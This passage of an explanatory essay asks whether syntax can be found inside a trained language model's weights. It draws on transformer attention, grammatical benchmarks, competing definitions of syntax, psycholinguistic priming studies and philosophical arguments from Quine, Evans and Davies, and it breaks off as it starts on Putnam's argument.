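# Whether syntax can be located in the weights of a trained language model

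## The claim, and the grammar and network terms needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Nobody writes grammatical rules into it. Training starts with random numbers and gives the network a great deal of text. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. This step repeats trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The resulting numbers are the network's weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Language models now write grammatical English, but they did not always. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) recall in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that a leading network of 2011 wrote of "consistent street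 forests".

Linguists explain what makes a sentence grammatical largely by its syntax, roughly the way its words combine into larger units (the word has several competing senses). Some researchers hold that the syntax behind a model's sentences must lie somewhere inside the network, and that a precise enough definition would let them find it. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. A model's weights produce its grammatical behaviour.
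2. A precise definition of syntax specifies what internal organisation would count as syntax.
3. Interpretability tools, the methods by which researchers examine the inside of a network, can detect that organisation.

So if a model has syntax, researchers can find it.

Premise 1 is true of everything a model does, including its recipes and its arithmetic mistakes. It is also true of models that nobody would credit with a grammar. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a stripped-down network that predicts each word from the one word before it. At best, such a network can approximate a table of how often one word follows another. Its weights produce whatever it gets right about English word order, but a table of word pairs captures little of English syntax. Access to the weights is not enough by itself either. Researchers can read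 every parameter of a model and record every internal response to a prompt, but, as Quanta Magazine puts it, the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

The dispute is over premises 2 and 3, and *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) challenges both. Against premise 2, it points out that nobody who looks inside a language model finds the category symbols, derivation rules and discrete trees of classical linguistics in their familiar form. This could mean that models manage without syntax or, equally, that the familiar form is the wrong thing to look for, and only a definition can settle which. Against premise 3, the paper objects that many of the tools have so much computing capacity that the structure they report may be their own rather than the model's. To avoid these problems, it sets language models aside and trains a network of 18,658 parameters on arithmetic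 expressions, whose grammar is known exactly.

A tool can also miss something that is there. A search that finds nothing therefore has at least three possible explanations: the model has no syntax, the definition described the wrong thing, or the tool was too weak. The argument's conclusion is useful only to the extent that researchers can tell these apart.

### Constituents, dependencies and agreement

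Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate grammatical agreement with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Its nine words come one after another, but they also form groups, and the groups nest inside each other:

((the keys (to (the cabinet))) (are (on (the table))))

Linguists call a group of words that behaves as one unit a constituent. "They" can replace "the keys to the cabinet", but no single word can replace "cabinet are on". In *Lecture 7* of a University of Waterloo course, Shi (2026) first divides a sentence into a subject, typically a noun phrase, and a predicate, typically a verb phrase, and then divides each of those again.

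A second tradition, dependency grammar, describes a sentence solely by directed links between pairs of words (Jurafsky and Martin 2021, an earlier draft of the same textbook). One link connects the verb "are" to its subject "keys", and others connect "keys" to the words that modify it. A diagram of a sentence's constituents or dependencies is called a syntax tree.

Subject-verb agreement shows why trees are useful. An English verb must match its subject in number, so "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" to agree with the plural "keys". Matching the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would wrongly give "is". The correct rule identifies the subject by its position in the tree, regardless of its distance from the verb. Linguists call this property structure dependence.

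One such sentence does not prove much, though, because the rule "match the first noun" also gives "are" here without using a tree. A sentence like "Among the papers the key to the drawers is hard to find" is needed to rule out both shortcuts, because the first noun and the nearest noun are both plural but the verb is singular.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each word position has one running vector, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers pass information to one another. At any depth, it is the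 sum of the original word vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every possible next word. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

Most of this work happens at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and agreement depends on it. After reading "The keys to the cabinet", the network predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet", which initially contains no information about "keys". For the plural subject to make "are" more probable than "is", attention has to move information about the subject's number to that position, directly or in several steps.

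A layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own weight matrices. Write *x*ᵢ for the vector at the current position *i* and *x*ⱼ for the vector at some position *j* no later than *i*. The head multiplies the current vector by a query matrix W_Q, and every available vector by a key matrix W_K and a value matrix W_V:

*q*ᵢ = *x*ᵢW_Q,  *k*ⱼ = *x*ⱼW_K,  *v*ⱼ = *x*ⱼW_V

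The query and key together determine how much position *j* matters to position *i*. The head takes their dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) and divides by the square root of their length *d*, which keeps the numbers from growing too large:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weightings that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head at "cabinet" gives "keys" a score of 3 and each of the other four positions, including its own, a score of 0. Then "keys" receives about 83 percent of the weighting and each of the others about 4 percent. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "cabinet". If the value vector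 of "keys" encodes that the word is plural, that information is now available at "cabinet", where the network predicts the next word.

Whether any trained model handles agreement with one such head is a matter for experiment. The formula shows only that it could.

### Weights and activations

Putting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ *x*ⱼᵀ / √*d*

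where the raised T marks a transpose, a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. This expression contains two kinds of number. The vectors *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are activations, and they change with every sentence. The matrices W_Q and W_K are weights. Training fixed them, and they are the same whether the input is about keys, cabinets or the French Revolution. In 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of the machine's memory while the program runs.

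Where to look for syntax depends on the difference between weights and activations. The tree of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" belongs only to that sentence. If a model represents the tree, it must do so in the activations, since the weights stay the same from one sentence to the next. (A sentence that occurred thousands of times in training might have left some trace in the weights, but a new sentence cannot have left one.) Whatever builds trees for arbitrary sentences has to work on sentences nobody has written yet, so it must be in the weights, which persist from one input to the next as the activations do not. The transformer's architecture persists too, but with random weights it produces gibberish.

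"Finding syntax in a language model" can mean finding a sentence's syntax tree or finding the grammar that produces it. A researcher who reads the correct tree out of the activations has found a product, just as someone could find a sorted list in a computer's memory without learning how the program sorts. Finding the grammar means finding the procedure. Testing one sentence after another will not reveal it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³⁶ strings of nine words, the length of the sentence about the keys, and no experiment will cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Olah finds the weights attractive because they are a finite description of what the network does on every input, if anyone can understand them.

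That condition is hard to meet because each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so on Olah's account nobody can interpret a weight without first knowing what the activations on either side of it represent. Searching the weights therefore depends on searching the activations, even though the two searches have different targets. Olah's comparison with a compiled program also somewhat weakens the complaint that no derivation rules are visible inside models, since source code isn't visible in a compiled program either. Engineers can sometimes work out what such a program does, but only if they have a good idea of what they are looking for.

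### How well models handle grammar

None of this would matter if models only seemed grammatical. Checking whether a model gives grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones is not a reliable test, because probability also depends on how common the words are. Futrell and Mahowald cite a comparison in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gave "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string was some 64 times more probable because the grammatical one uses rarer words.

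The standard remedy is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The context is the same for both verbs, so its plausibility cannot favour either. A table of word sequences up to four words long cannot pass this test, because "keys" and "are" are too far apart to fit in one entry. In the GPT-2 results that Futrell and Mahowald reproduce, the correct verb was more probable for every plural subject and for 79 percent of singular subjects. People produce the right verb in such sentences 85 percent of the time. Probability is still an indirect measure of grammaticality. Li and Kim note in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (2026) that it also depends on word frequency, plausibility and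 world knowledge, and a minimal pair controls for these only as far as its design allows. For example, "is" and "are" are not equally common.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a systematic review of research on the syntactic abilities of transformer language models. From 636 candidate articles, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025, it selected the 337 that tested these abilities empirically and recorded 3,074 results. Its most comparable figures come from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs that covers 67 types of contrast. The average BLiMP score across 25 papers was 72 percent, where guessing gives 50. This average probably understates what the models of 2026 can do, because it includes small models, and larger models and those with more training data tended to score higher. Of 368 results for single categories, all but eight were above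 chance, and the best model equalled or beat human scores in seven of eleven categories.

Median scores were above 85 percent for every kind of agreement, but mostly below 75 for phenomena that Graichen and colleagues place where syntax meets meaning. One of these is binding, which governs what "himself" can refer to and rules out "Carlos said that Lori helped himself". Another concerns words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context, so "The truck has ever tipped over" is ungrammatical. Ellipsis, the omission of words that the listener can fill in, was an exception, and several models matched or outperformed people on it. The reviewers suspect that the test items were easy, since BLiMP covers only one narrow type of ellipsis.

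Outside BLiMP the pattern is less clear. The review contains 1,557 further accuracy scores from 76 studies and 113 languages. In a statistical model of these scores that accounts for how well resourced each language is, agreement is again above average, though 77 percent of the results in that category come from a single study. Negation and argument structure (the pattern of participants that a verb requires) are again below average, but so is hierarchical structure. That category includes deep nesting and clauses inside clauses, which seem to need trees most and have little to do with meaning. Graichen and colleagues suggest that the category is too mixed. They may be right, but the result is still a problem for anyone who infers tree-building from good agreement scores.

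Models that did well on one BLiMP phenomenon tended to do well on the others, which the reviewers read as a sign of a general syntactic ability. This pattern is weaker evidence for a single grammar inside the network, because more training or greater size could improve many separate tricks at once. There is little evidence yet to decide between these readings, since only 19 percent of the studies intervened on a model to see what its behaviour depends on. The range of models and languages is also narrow. BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, accounts for 30 percent of the results, and 69 percent of the articles concern English alone.

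The gap between agreement and the other phenomena depends on how one classifies them. Graichen and colleagues count island effects, which rule out questions like "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", among the phenomena that involve meaning, whereas many linguists regard them as syntax. The reviewers also mention another research group that classifies negation as reasoning and words like "ever" as semantics. Under that group's classification, a model that fails with "ever" has not made a syntactic error.

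## Five things the word "syntax" can mean

Disagreement about what counts as syntax goes deeper than the classification of words like "ever". Two researchers can each report syntax inside a language model and have found different kinds of thing. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, trace many of the conflicting results in this field to studies that leave unclear which aspect of syntax they are about. At least five senses of the word are in use, and each gives a search inside a network a different target:

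1. A set of well-formed strings. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" belongs to the set for English, and the same string with "is" does not. A search would look for whatever separates the strings inside the set from those outside it.
2. The structures of those strings, which linguists draw as syntax trees. A search would look for a state of the network, while it processes one sentence, that corresponds to that sentence's tree.
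3. The rules that generate the structures, or the single operation that does so. A search would look in the weights for something that does this work for every sentence.
4. The procedure by which a person or a machine analyses a sentence word by word. A search would look for the intermediate states and for the steps between them.
5. The manipulation of symbols by their form alone, which is what logicians mean by syntax. From "P" and "if P then Q" a logician may write down "Q" without knowing what either letter stands for. A search would look for states that work as symbols, and for operations that depend only on which symbols they are.

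### One string with two structures

"I saw the man with the telescope" can mean that the speaker used a telescope or that the man had one. Each reading has its own grouping:

(I ((saw (the man)) (with (the telescope))))

(I (saw (the man (with (the telescope)))))

If syntax is a set of strings, the sentence is one member of the set and there is nothing more to explain. If syntax means structures, the sentence has two. A grammar can generate both with one rule that attaches "with the telescope" to a verb phrase and another that attaches it to a noun phrase. A word-by-word procedure has no basis for choosing between the groupings before it reaches "with", and from then on it must either pick one or keep both. Logicians avoid the problem by designing notations in which every formula has exactly one structure, so they would translate the sentence into two different formulas.

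Kulmizev and Nivre consider such ambiguity perhaps the most obvious evidence that sentences have a hierarchical structure as well as a word order, since both readings have the same words in the same order. The ambiguity also complicates the search for trees, because a researcher needs a context that settles the reading, such as an earlier sentence about who owned the telescope. If the network's internal state is the same in both contexts, it does not represent the difference between the trees, but if the states differ, the difference may still come from what the contexts mean.

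A language partly signals its structure, which is not directly observable, through word order, endings, and small words like "from". Kulmizev and Nivre call these devices coding properties. Their example is "the dog chased the cat from the room" and its Finnish equivalent, "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta". Most linguists would give the two sentences a similar structure. But English shows which animal did the chasing mainly by word order, while Finnish shows it by case endings, so the Finnish words can in principle change places without changing their roles.

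Agreement is also a coding property, so a high agreement score shows that a model is sensitive to one signal of structure. In English that signal is rather limited, usually a choice between two verb forms. The same caution applies to failures, because a model that pays little attention to word order might be getting the structure from somewhere else. An English speaker, for example, can use the verb ending to work out who is chasing whom in the scrambled string "chases the cats the dog".

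### Two grammars for the same strings

Even when no string is ambiguous, the strings alone do not determine their structure. In the two small grammars below, an arrow means "may consist of", NP is a noun phrase, N is "keys", "cabinet" or "office", and P is "to" or "in".

| Grammar R | Grammar L |
|---|---|
| NP → the N | NP → the N |
| NP → the N P NP | NP → NP P the N |

Both grammars generate "the keys", "the keys to the cabinet", "the keys to the cabinet in the office" and so on without limit. Both exclude "keys the to". Every string that one generates, the other generates as well, but they group the words differently:

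R: (the keys to (the cabinet in (the office)))

L: (((the keys) to the cabinet) in the office)

Under grammar R, "the cabinet in the office" is a constituent, which fits the reading where the cabinet is in the office. Under grammar L, that phrase is not a constituent but "the keys to the cabinet" is, which fits the reading where the keys are in the office and the cabinet may be elsewhere.

A grammar's weak generative capacity is the set of strings it generates, and its strong generative capacity is the set of structures it assigns to those strings. Linguists also apply both terms to classes of grammars. R and L are weakly equivalent but not strongly equivalent, so a test based only on which strings are well formed cannot distinguish them, however many strings it uses.

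A device with no trees can pass the same test. It accepts "the", then a noun, and then either stops or accepts a preposition and starts again. If it also stores whether the first noun was plural, it will choose correctly between "are" and "is" after every phrase in this fragment of English. Larger fragments are harder because English allows clauses in the middle of other clauses, and no device with a fixed amount of memory can handle such nesting to unlimited depth. But nobody can test a model to unlimited depth, and most people lose track after two or three levels.

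Looking for a set of strings in a language model is also difficult because the model does not define one. It gives every string some probability above zero, so somebody has to decide which ones count as well-formed. The GPT-2 example of the dead snails and the expired crustaceans shows that a single probability cut-off cannot separate them from the rest.

### Merge

Grammars R and L are lists of rules for particular kinds of phrase. In the Minimalist Program, the later form of his theory, Noam Chomsky replaces such lists with one operation, called Merge. It takes two syntactic objects, A and B, and forms the new object {A, B}, which can itself go into the next application of Merge. Four applications build the subject of the running example:

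1. {the, cabinet}
2. {to, {the, cabinet}}
3. {keys, {to, {the, cabinet}}}
4. {the, {keys, {to, {the, cabinet}}}}

Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick (2023), in *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge*, define the set of possible syntactic objects as the "free, non-associative, commutative magma" over a starting set of words and grammatical features. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two members into another member. "Commutative" means that the order of the two does not matter:

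Merge(A, B) = Merge(B, A)

"Non-associative" means that the grouping does:

Merge(A, Merge(B, C)) ≠ Merge(Merge(A, B), C)

"Free" means that two results are the same only when commutativity makes them so. The objects that satisfy this definition are trees that always branch in two, with no left-to-right order between the branches. So the object in step 4 corresponds equally well to "the keys to the cabinet" and to "cabinet the to keys the". Word order comes from a separate process, externalization, which *The Algebraic Structure of Morphosyntax* (2025) describes as arranging the tree in a plane and filtering the results.

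Merge can also reuse part of something it has already built. In "I wonder which cabinet the keys open", the phrase "which cabinet" comes early, but listeners understand it as the object of "open". According to *Old and New Minimalism* (2023), Merge works on a workspace, a collection of words and trees available for the computation. A tree's accessible terms are all the subtrees below its root. Merge can take one of these, here "which cabinet" inside "the keys open which cabinet", and combine it with the rest of the tree. Linguists call this Internal Merge, and they call combining two separate objects External Merge.

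Finding Merge in a network would therefore require more than finding trees. The network would need an operation that takes two inputs, ignores their order, preserves their grouping and can apply to its own output. In her lecture *Generative Linguistics versus Generative AI*, Marcolli (2024) holds that researchers can read syntax trees, imperfectly, from a transformer's attention, and separately asks how far the network reconstructs the mechanism that builds them.

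She also gives a precise criterion for a narrower target, a single grammatical relation. A relation is "exactly attention-detectable" if some query and key matrices make the main word of every tree attend most to a word that stands in that relation to it. It is approximately detectable if this holds for nearly every tree in a large enough set. For example, if "are" and every other main verb in a collection of sentences attend most to their subjects, the subject relation meets the criterion for that collection. But the criterion concerns only where the attention goes, so a network could meet it without combining anything into a larger unit.

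Even an operation with the right algebra might not be syntax. *The Algebraic Structure of Morphosyntax* uses the same kind of magma to build the internal structure of words, with grammatical features instead of words at the ends of the branches. An operation found in a network might therefore be combining "key" with "plural" to form a word, rather than combining words to form a sentence.

*Generative Grammar and the Faculty of Language* (Chomsky, Gallego and Ott, 2019) describes generative grammar as the study of a human faculty. If a network produced the same trees as people in a different way, it would have syntax in the sense of structures but not in the sense of the generating operation. This would not refute Chomsky's claim, which is about people.

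### Different trees for the same sentence

Anyone looking for the tree of a sentence must first decide which tree that is. If every group splits into exactly two parts, nine words in a fixed order have 1,430 possible groupings. Linguists agree on which of these are hopeless, but the theories they use do not agree on a single answer. Here is a conventional constituent tree of the running example, where S is the sentence, VP a verb phrase and PP a prepositional phrase:

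```
S
├─ NP
│  ├─ the
│  ├─ keys
│  └─ PP
│     ├─ to
│     └─ NP
│        ├─ the
│        └─ cabinet
└─ VP
   ├─ are
   └─ PP
      ├─ on
      └─ NP
         ├─ the
         └─ table
```

Merge could not build this tree, because the first noun phrase has three branches. The labels are also open to dispute. The overview article *Syntax* describes approaches that leave the branching points unlabeled and put all the information at the ends of the branches.

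In a dependency tree, the head is the word at the upper end of each link. Kulmizev and Nivre compare two conventions for choosing heads. Universal Dependencies (UD) prefers content words, such as nouns and most verbs. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) follows an older practice of choosing function words, such as prepositions and forms of "be". In the trees below, each word is placed under its head.

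Universal Dependencies:

```
table
├─ keys
│  ├─ the
│  └─ cabinet
│     ├─ to
│     └─ the
├─ are
├─ on
└─ the
```

Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies:

```
are
├─ keys
│  ├─ the
│  └─ to
│     └─ cabinet
│        └─ the
└─ on
   └─ table
      └─ the
```

Only the three articles keep the same head in both trees. The other six words either change heads or move to or from the top of the tree. The link between "are" and its subject "keys", which makes agreement easy to describe, exists only in the surface-syntactic tree. In the UD tree, both words attach to "table". A researcher who found a direct connection between subject and verb could count it as evidence for one tree and against the other, although both are respectable analyses of the same sentence.

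Software can partly convert trees from one theory to another, but Kulmizev and Nivre warn that the conversion is usually heuristic and loses information, so the representations are not strictly comparable. Experiments on activations can test whether probes recover one convention more easily than the other.

### Analysing a sentence word by word

The UD tree has a second drawback for studying a model that reads from left to right. The model must choose between "are" and "is" before it reaches "table", the head of "keys" in that tree, so it cannot use the finished UD tree to make the verb agree. The surface-syntactic tree is also unfinished at that point, but the part that matters for agreement is nearly complete.

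A theory of the finished tree leaves open what structure should exist halfway through a sentence. A parsing procedure specifies that, and the same grammar allows several procedures. A bottom-up parser assembles a phrase only after it has read the parts. After "The keys to the cabinet", it holds a noun phrase but has no record that a verb phrase must follow. A top-down parser starts from the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, so at the same point it holds an unfilled place for the verb phrase. Both can end with the same tree. If a researcher finds no sign of an expected verb phrase inside a network, this is evidence against only the top-down procedure.

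Models' predictions do reflect expectations about structure. Kulmizev and Nivre describe a 2019 experiment by Futrell and colleagues with sentences like "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office", where "as" signals that a main clause is still to come. The experiment measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. In all the models, the clause about the nurse had lower surprisal with "as" at the start of the sentence than without it. A model that fully tracked the structure should also have given higher surprisal to the sentence ending after "textbook" when it began with "as". Only two of the models did. The others had apparently learned that "as" makes a second clause likely but not that it makes one necessary, so they had part of the state that a parser would need.

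### Whether people have only trees

The meanings so far treat syntax as constituents, or as dependencies that play a similar role. In January 2026, Yngwie Nielsen and Morten Christiansen challenged this assumption for people in a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, *Evidence for the Representation of Non-Hierarchical Structures in Language*. They argue that people also store patterns of word classes, such as noun and verb, that cut across constituents.

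The two psychologists explain their method in an interview in *Are Trees Real?*, an episode of the podcast Because Language. Participants saw three words and decided as fast as they could whether the words could appear together in an English sentence, as "book that my" can but "am that the" cannot. The experiments relied on priming, in which a recent experience speeds up the processing of something similar. Participants accepted a sequence faster when the one before it had the same pattern of word classes. For example, "wondered if you" has the same pattern as "knew that she", although the two share no words and neither is a constituent. There were four experiments in English, two with 40 undergraduates each and two with 200 people each from an online platform. SciTechDaily's *Have We Been Wrong About Language for 70 Years?* (2026) reports that Nielsen and Christiansen also found priming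 in an eye-tracking study and in recorded phone conversations.

People might silently complete the fragments, in which case a constituent would be priming them after all. To test this, the researchers compared fragments such as "live in a" with complete phrases such as "live in a car". If silent completion explained the priming, supplying the missing word should have helped, but it did not. This is evidence against the objection, though weaker than a difference would have been. Another flaw in the first experiment, which Nielsen acknowledges in the interview, was that it included sequences like "of the best" that can be constituents in some sentences. The researchers then searched a large corpus for sequences that are never or almost never constituents, such as those ending in "in the".

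Nielsen and Christiansen's earlier conference paper, *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?* (2023), used the same kind of task with 40 participants and then with 57. Participants responded 32 milliseconds faster after a matching pattern in the first experiment, where responses otherwise took about 880 milliseconds, and 31 milliseconds faster in the second, where the 95 percent interval for the effect just included zero. In the second experiment, they were also 58 milliseconds faster after a matching pattern than after the same word classes in reverse order, so the order seems to matter as well as the classes. In telephone dialogues, speakers repeated each other's non-constituent patterns more than randomly paired speakers did. The average was only 0.007 on a scale from zero to one, after a strict procedure excluded verbatim repetition and anything that constituents could explain.

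Nielsen and Christiansen draw limited conclusions from the 2026 paper. Nielsen says in the interview that they cannot claim to have shown there are no trees, only that "there is more than just trees". Christiansen goes further and doubts that people have trees in their heads when they talk, though he stresses that this is a hypothesis. He suggests that the patterns work as a glue between constructions, the stored pairings of form and meaning from which, on some theories, speakers assemble sentences. The Argentine outlet Perfil points out that the findings are awkward for those theories too, and adds that a follower of Chomsky could call the patterns shortcuts of use and deny that they belong to grammatical knowledge. In terms of the five senses, this reply places the patterns in the procedure and leaves the rules unchanged. That position is coherent, but it makes the rules harder to test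 with evidence from behaviour.

Other experiments still favour hierarchy. The 2023 paper itself cites a study by Scheepers in which people were primed by where a relative clause attached in the tree, even though the sequence of words was the same. Word-class patterns cannot easily explain that. Brennan and Hale (2019), in *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, recorded people's electrical brain activity as they listened to an audiobook. Predictions based on hierarchical structure accounted for part of the response that purely sequential predictions did not. Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, asked people to interpret phrases like "second blue ball". Participants took this to mean the second of the blue balls, which is the hierarchical reading, rather than a ball that is both blue and second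 in the row, which is the word-order reading. A neural network learned to do the same, but it strongly favoured the word-order reading when its training examples fit both.

*Hierarchical Structure in Sequence Processing* lists as evidence for hierarchy the ability to rearrange words within a structure, as when "the girl who fed the boy chased the dog" becomes "the dog who fed the girl chased the boy". This evidence isn't decisive. Both sentences have the same sequence of word classes, so a stored flat pattern would also allow the exchange. The article also lists generalization to new lengths, which is a harder test for flat patterns.

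People probably have both hierarchical structure and sequential patterns, in proportions nobody knows. In the running example, "are on the" is a verb, a preposition and an article, and it crosses two constituent boundaries. If Nielsen and Christiansen are right, people have something like this pattern as part of what they know about their language. A definition of syntax that excluded such patterns would leave out that knowledge, and it could lead a researcher to dismiss as a statistical trick a network component that responds to them.

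### What each sense leaves open

The set of well-formed strings is the easiest sense of "syntax" to test from outside a network, but it gives a researcher very little guidance on what to look for inside. Grammar R, grammar L and the device without trees would leave different traces in the network, and the set of strings gives no reason to expect one of them over the others.

When "syntax" means structures, the main open question is how much conversion to allow when comparing a network's states with a tree. The states might match the surface-syntactic tree directly but match the UD tree only after conversion. Almost any state can be made to match almost any tree if every conversion is allowed. But a network could fail a test that allows no conversion merely because it uses a convention that no linguist has written down.

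Word order is a particular problem for the generating operation, Merge. Merge builds objects without any order, whereas a transformer has access to word order from its first layer. The theory was not written with transformers in mind, and it does not specify whether an operation that always uses order could still count as Merge or whether the network would need a separate unordered stage.

A transformer computes in two directions, from one word to the next and from one layer to the next at the same word. The steps of a word-by-word parser could correspond to either direction or to some mixture, and the choice determines which activations a researcher should compare.

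The logician's sense, by contrast, excludes too little. A network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whatever they stand for, so everything it does is syntactic in this sense, including writing recipes. A stricter version would require discrete symbols and operations on them, but a researcher would then have to specify which patterns of activation count as the same symbol. The philosopher John Searle argued that such assignments are always made by an observer.

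## Having a grammar as against behaving as if one had it

Grammars R and L generate the same strings, so no collection of strings can show which of them a speaker has. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, questioned whether it makes sense to say that a speaker has one and not the other. He imagines two schools in Denmark. The boys in one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the boys in the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars generate the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Each grammar fits what every boy says, in that it describes it correctly, but guides only the boys who learned from it.

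For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it, can state it, and act as they do because of it. Native speakers of English fit both grammars in the way a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, but neither grammar guides them, apart from what they remember from school.

A current language model, whose training text included grammar books, can recite the rule of subject-verb agreement. This doesn't show that the rule plays any part in the model's choice between "are" and "is".

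Noam Chomsky's view lies between fitting and guiding. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* describes him as holding that people build and understand sentences according to unconscious rules. On this view, if two grammars produce the same sentences, one can still be right and the other wrong, because only one is in the speaker's mind. Quine grants that speakers must have some habit of building sentences in a treelike way, since there is no limit to the sentences they can produce, but he doubts that they unconsciously prefer one set of rules to another with the same output.

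One grammar might divide a string ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. Grammars L and R differ in this way over "the keys to the cabinet in the office". Quine thinks asking native speakers which division is right would not help, because the researchers have no test for a "real" constituent and so do not understand their own question. He wants evidence from what speakers are disposed to do beyond accepting strings as well-formed, and suggests that their willingness to make certain transformations or inferences might qualify.

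Chomsky replied in later work that Quine had described the normal condition of science. Evidence is always compatible with more than one theory, yet physicists still think there is a fact about the inside of the sun. Linguists can also use any relevant evidence, including experiments and facts about other languages. Martin and Smith (1974) point out that Quine himself extends this kind of indeterminacy to all theories, so it cannot be a special defect of grammars.

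This reply shows that the question is meaningful but doesn't supply the test that Quine wanted. Psychologists have since supplied part of it. For example, Scheepers found priming in how people attach relative clauses, and their tendency to reuse a recent attachment is an observable disposition. With networks, researchers can go further and examine causes directly. They need a notion of guidance that doesn't require the network to state its rules.

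### A hundred sentences from twenty facts

The philosopher Gareth Evans offered such a notion in 1981. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, the predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy, and so on. A sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so the language has a hundred sentences. For example, "Fa" means that John is bald.

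A speaker could understand all of them in at least two ways. She could have a hundred separate pieces of knowledge, one for each sentence. Or she could have ten about names and ten about predicates, plus a way of combining them. Both speakers would pass any test of what the sentences mean, but they would learn and forget differently:

| What happens | A hundred separate facts | Twenty facts that combine |
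|---|---|---|
| The speaker learns a new name from one sentence | She understands that sentence | She understands all ten sentences with the name |
| She loses one stored fact | She loses one sentence | She loses ten sentences |
| She loses two stored facts, in the second case a name and a predicate | She loses two sentences | She loses nineteen sentences |

(The last figure is nineteen because one sentence contains both the lost name and the lost predicate.)

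Evans did not require the speaker to be aware of any of this. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes the view as being about dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. A theory of those dispositions has to fit the causal structure of the physical states behind them, presumably brain states. If the twenty-fact theory is right, one state of the speaker helps to explain her understanding of all ten sentences about John, whereas the hundred-fact theory implies that there is no such state.

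Evans was writing about meaning, but the test also applies to grammar. Ten nouns like "keys" and ten phrases like "to the cabinet" can be combined into a hundred subjects. A model that chooses the right verb form after all of them might have stored a hundred word sequences, or it might have stored whether each noun is singular or plural and use a single mechanism to make the verb match.

In a language model, ablation can serve as the test that forgetting provides in people. Removing a component that stores one word sequence should damage agreement in one test sentence, while removing one that stores the fact that "keys" is plural should damage it in all ten. Removing the mechanism that matches verbs to nouns in number should damage agreement after every noun, but the model should still prefer "these keys" to "this keys" if that choice relies on a different mechanism. Researchers can also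 test learning by teaching the model an invented plural noun in one sentence and checking whether it then chooses "are" after that noun in the other nine.

In 1987 Martin Davies refined the test by separating what it is to have such knowledge from the evidence for it. On his account, the causal structure of the speaker's abilities must mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. When the derivations of several sentences use the same rule, a single state of the speaker must help explain how she handles each of them. Patterns of learning and loss are only evidence of this causal structure.

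The distinction is useful because the effects of damage can be misleading. One injury could destroy two separately stored facts if they lie in the same bit of brain tissue. Similarly, ablating an attention head that moves many kinds of information could impair a model's performance on sentences that have no rule in common. A network could also store the same fact twice, in which case removing one copy would not change its behavior.

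Davies's version may also help distinguish grammars R and L, which patterns of loss cannot do. Each grammar has one rule for short noun phrases and one for longer ones, so a speaker of either who lost the second rule would be left with short phrases such as "the keys". But in deriving "the keys to the cabinet in the office", R builds "the cabinet in the office" as an intermediate step, while L builds "the keys to the cabinet". If the mirroring requirement covers intermediate steps as well as rules, the two grammars predict different shared causes.

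A serious objection to both versions is that they concern which abilities have a common cause but leave open what that cause represents. Suppose a single component contributes to all ten sentences with "keys". It might record that "keys" is plural, that "keys" goes with "are", or merely that the word was "keys", with other components doing the rest. Theories with different rules will therefore all pass if they have the same pattern of shared causes among abilities.

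A defender can narrow the choice with more evidence. If the component also affects "these keys" and the later pronoun "they", then "plural" describes it better than "goes with 'are'". But someone still has to propose what each state stands for before anyone can check it. In neural network research, an alignment map is the rule that pairs internal states with the states of a proposed algorithm or grammar. A match is weaker evidence when researchers have more freedom in choosing the map.

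### The rock and the wall

Two philosophers argued that this freedom makes such matches worthless. Hilary Putnam's argument, from an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, is about finite-state automata. These are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument in detail. For automata that take no input, it runs roughly as follows:

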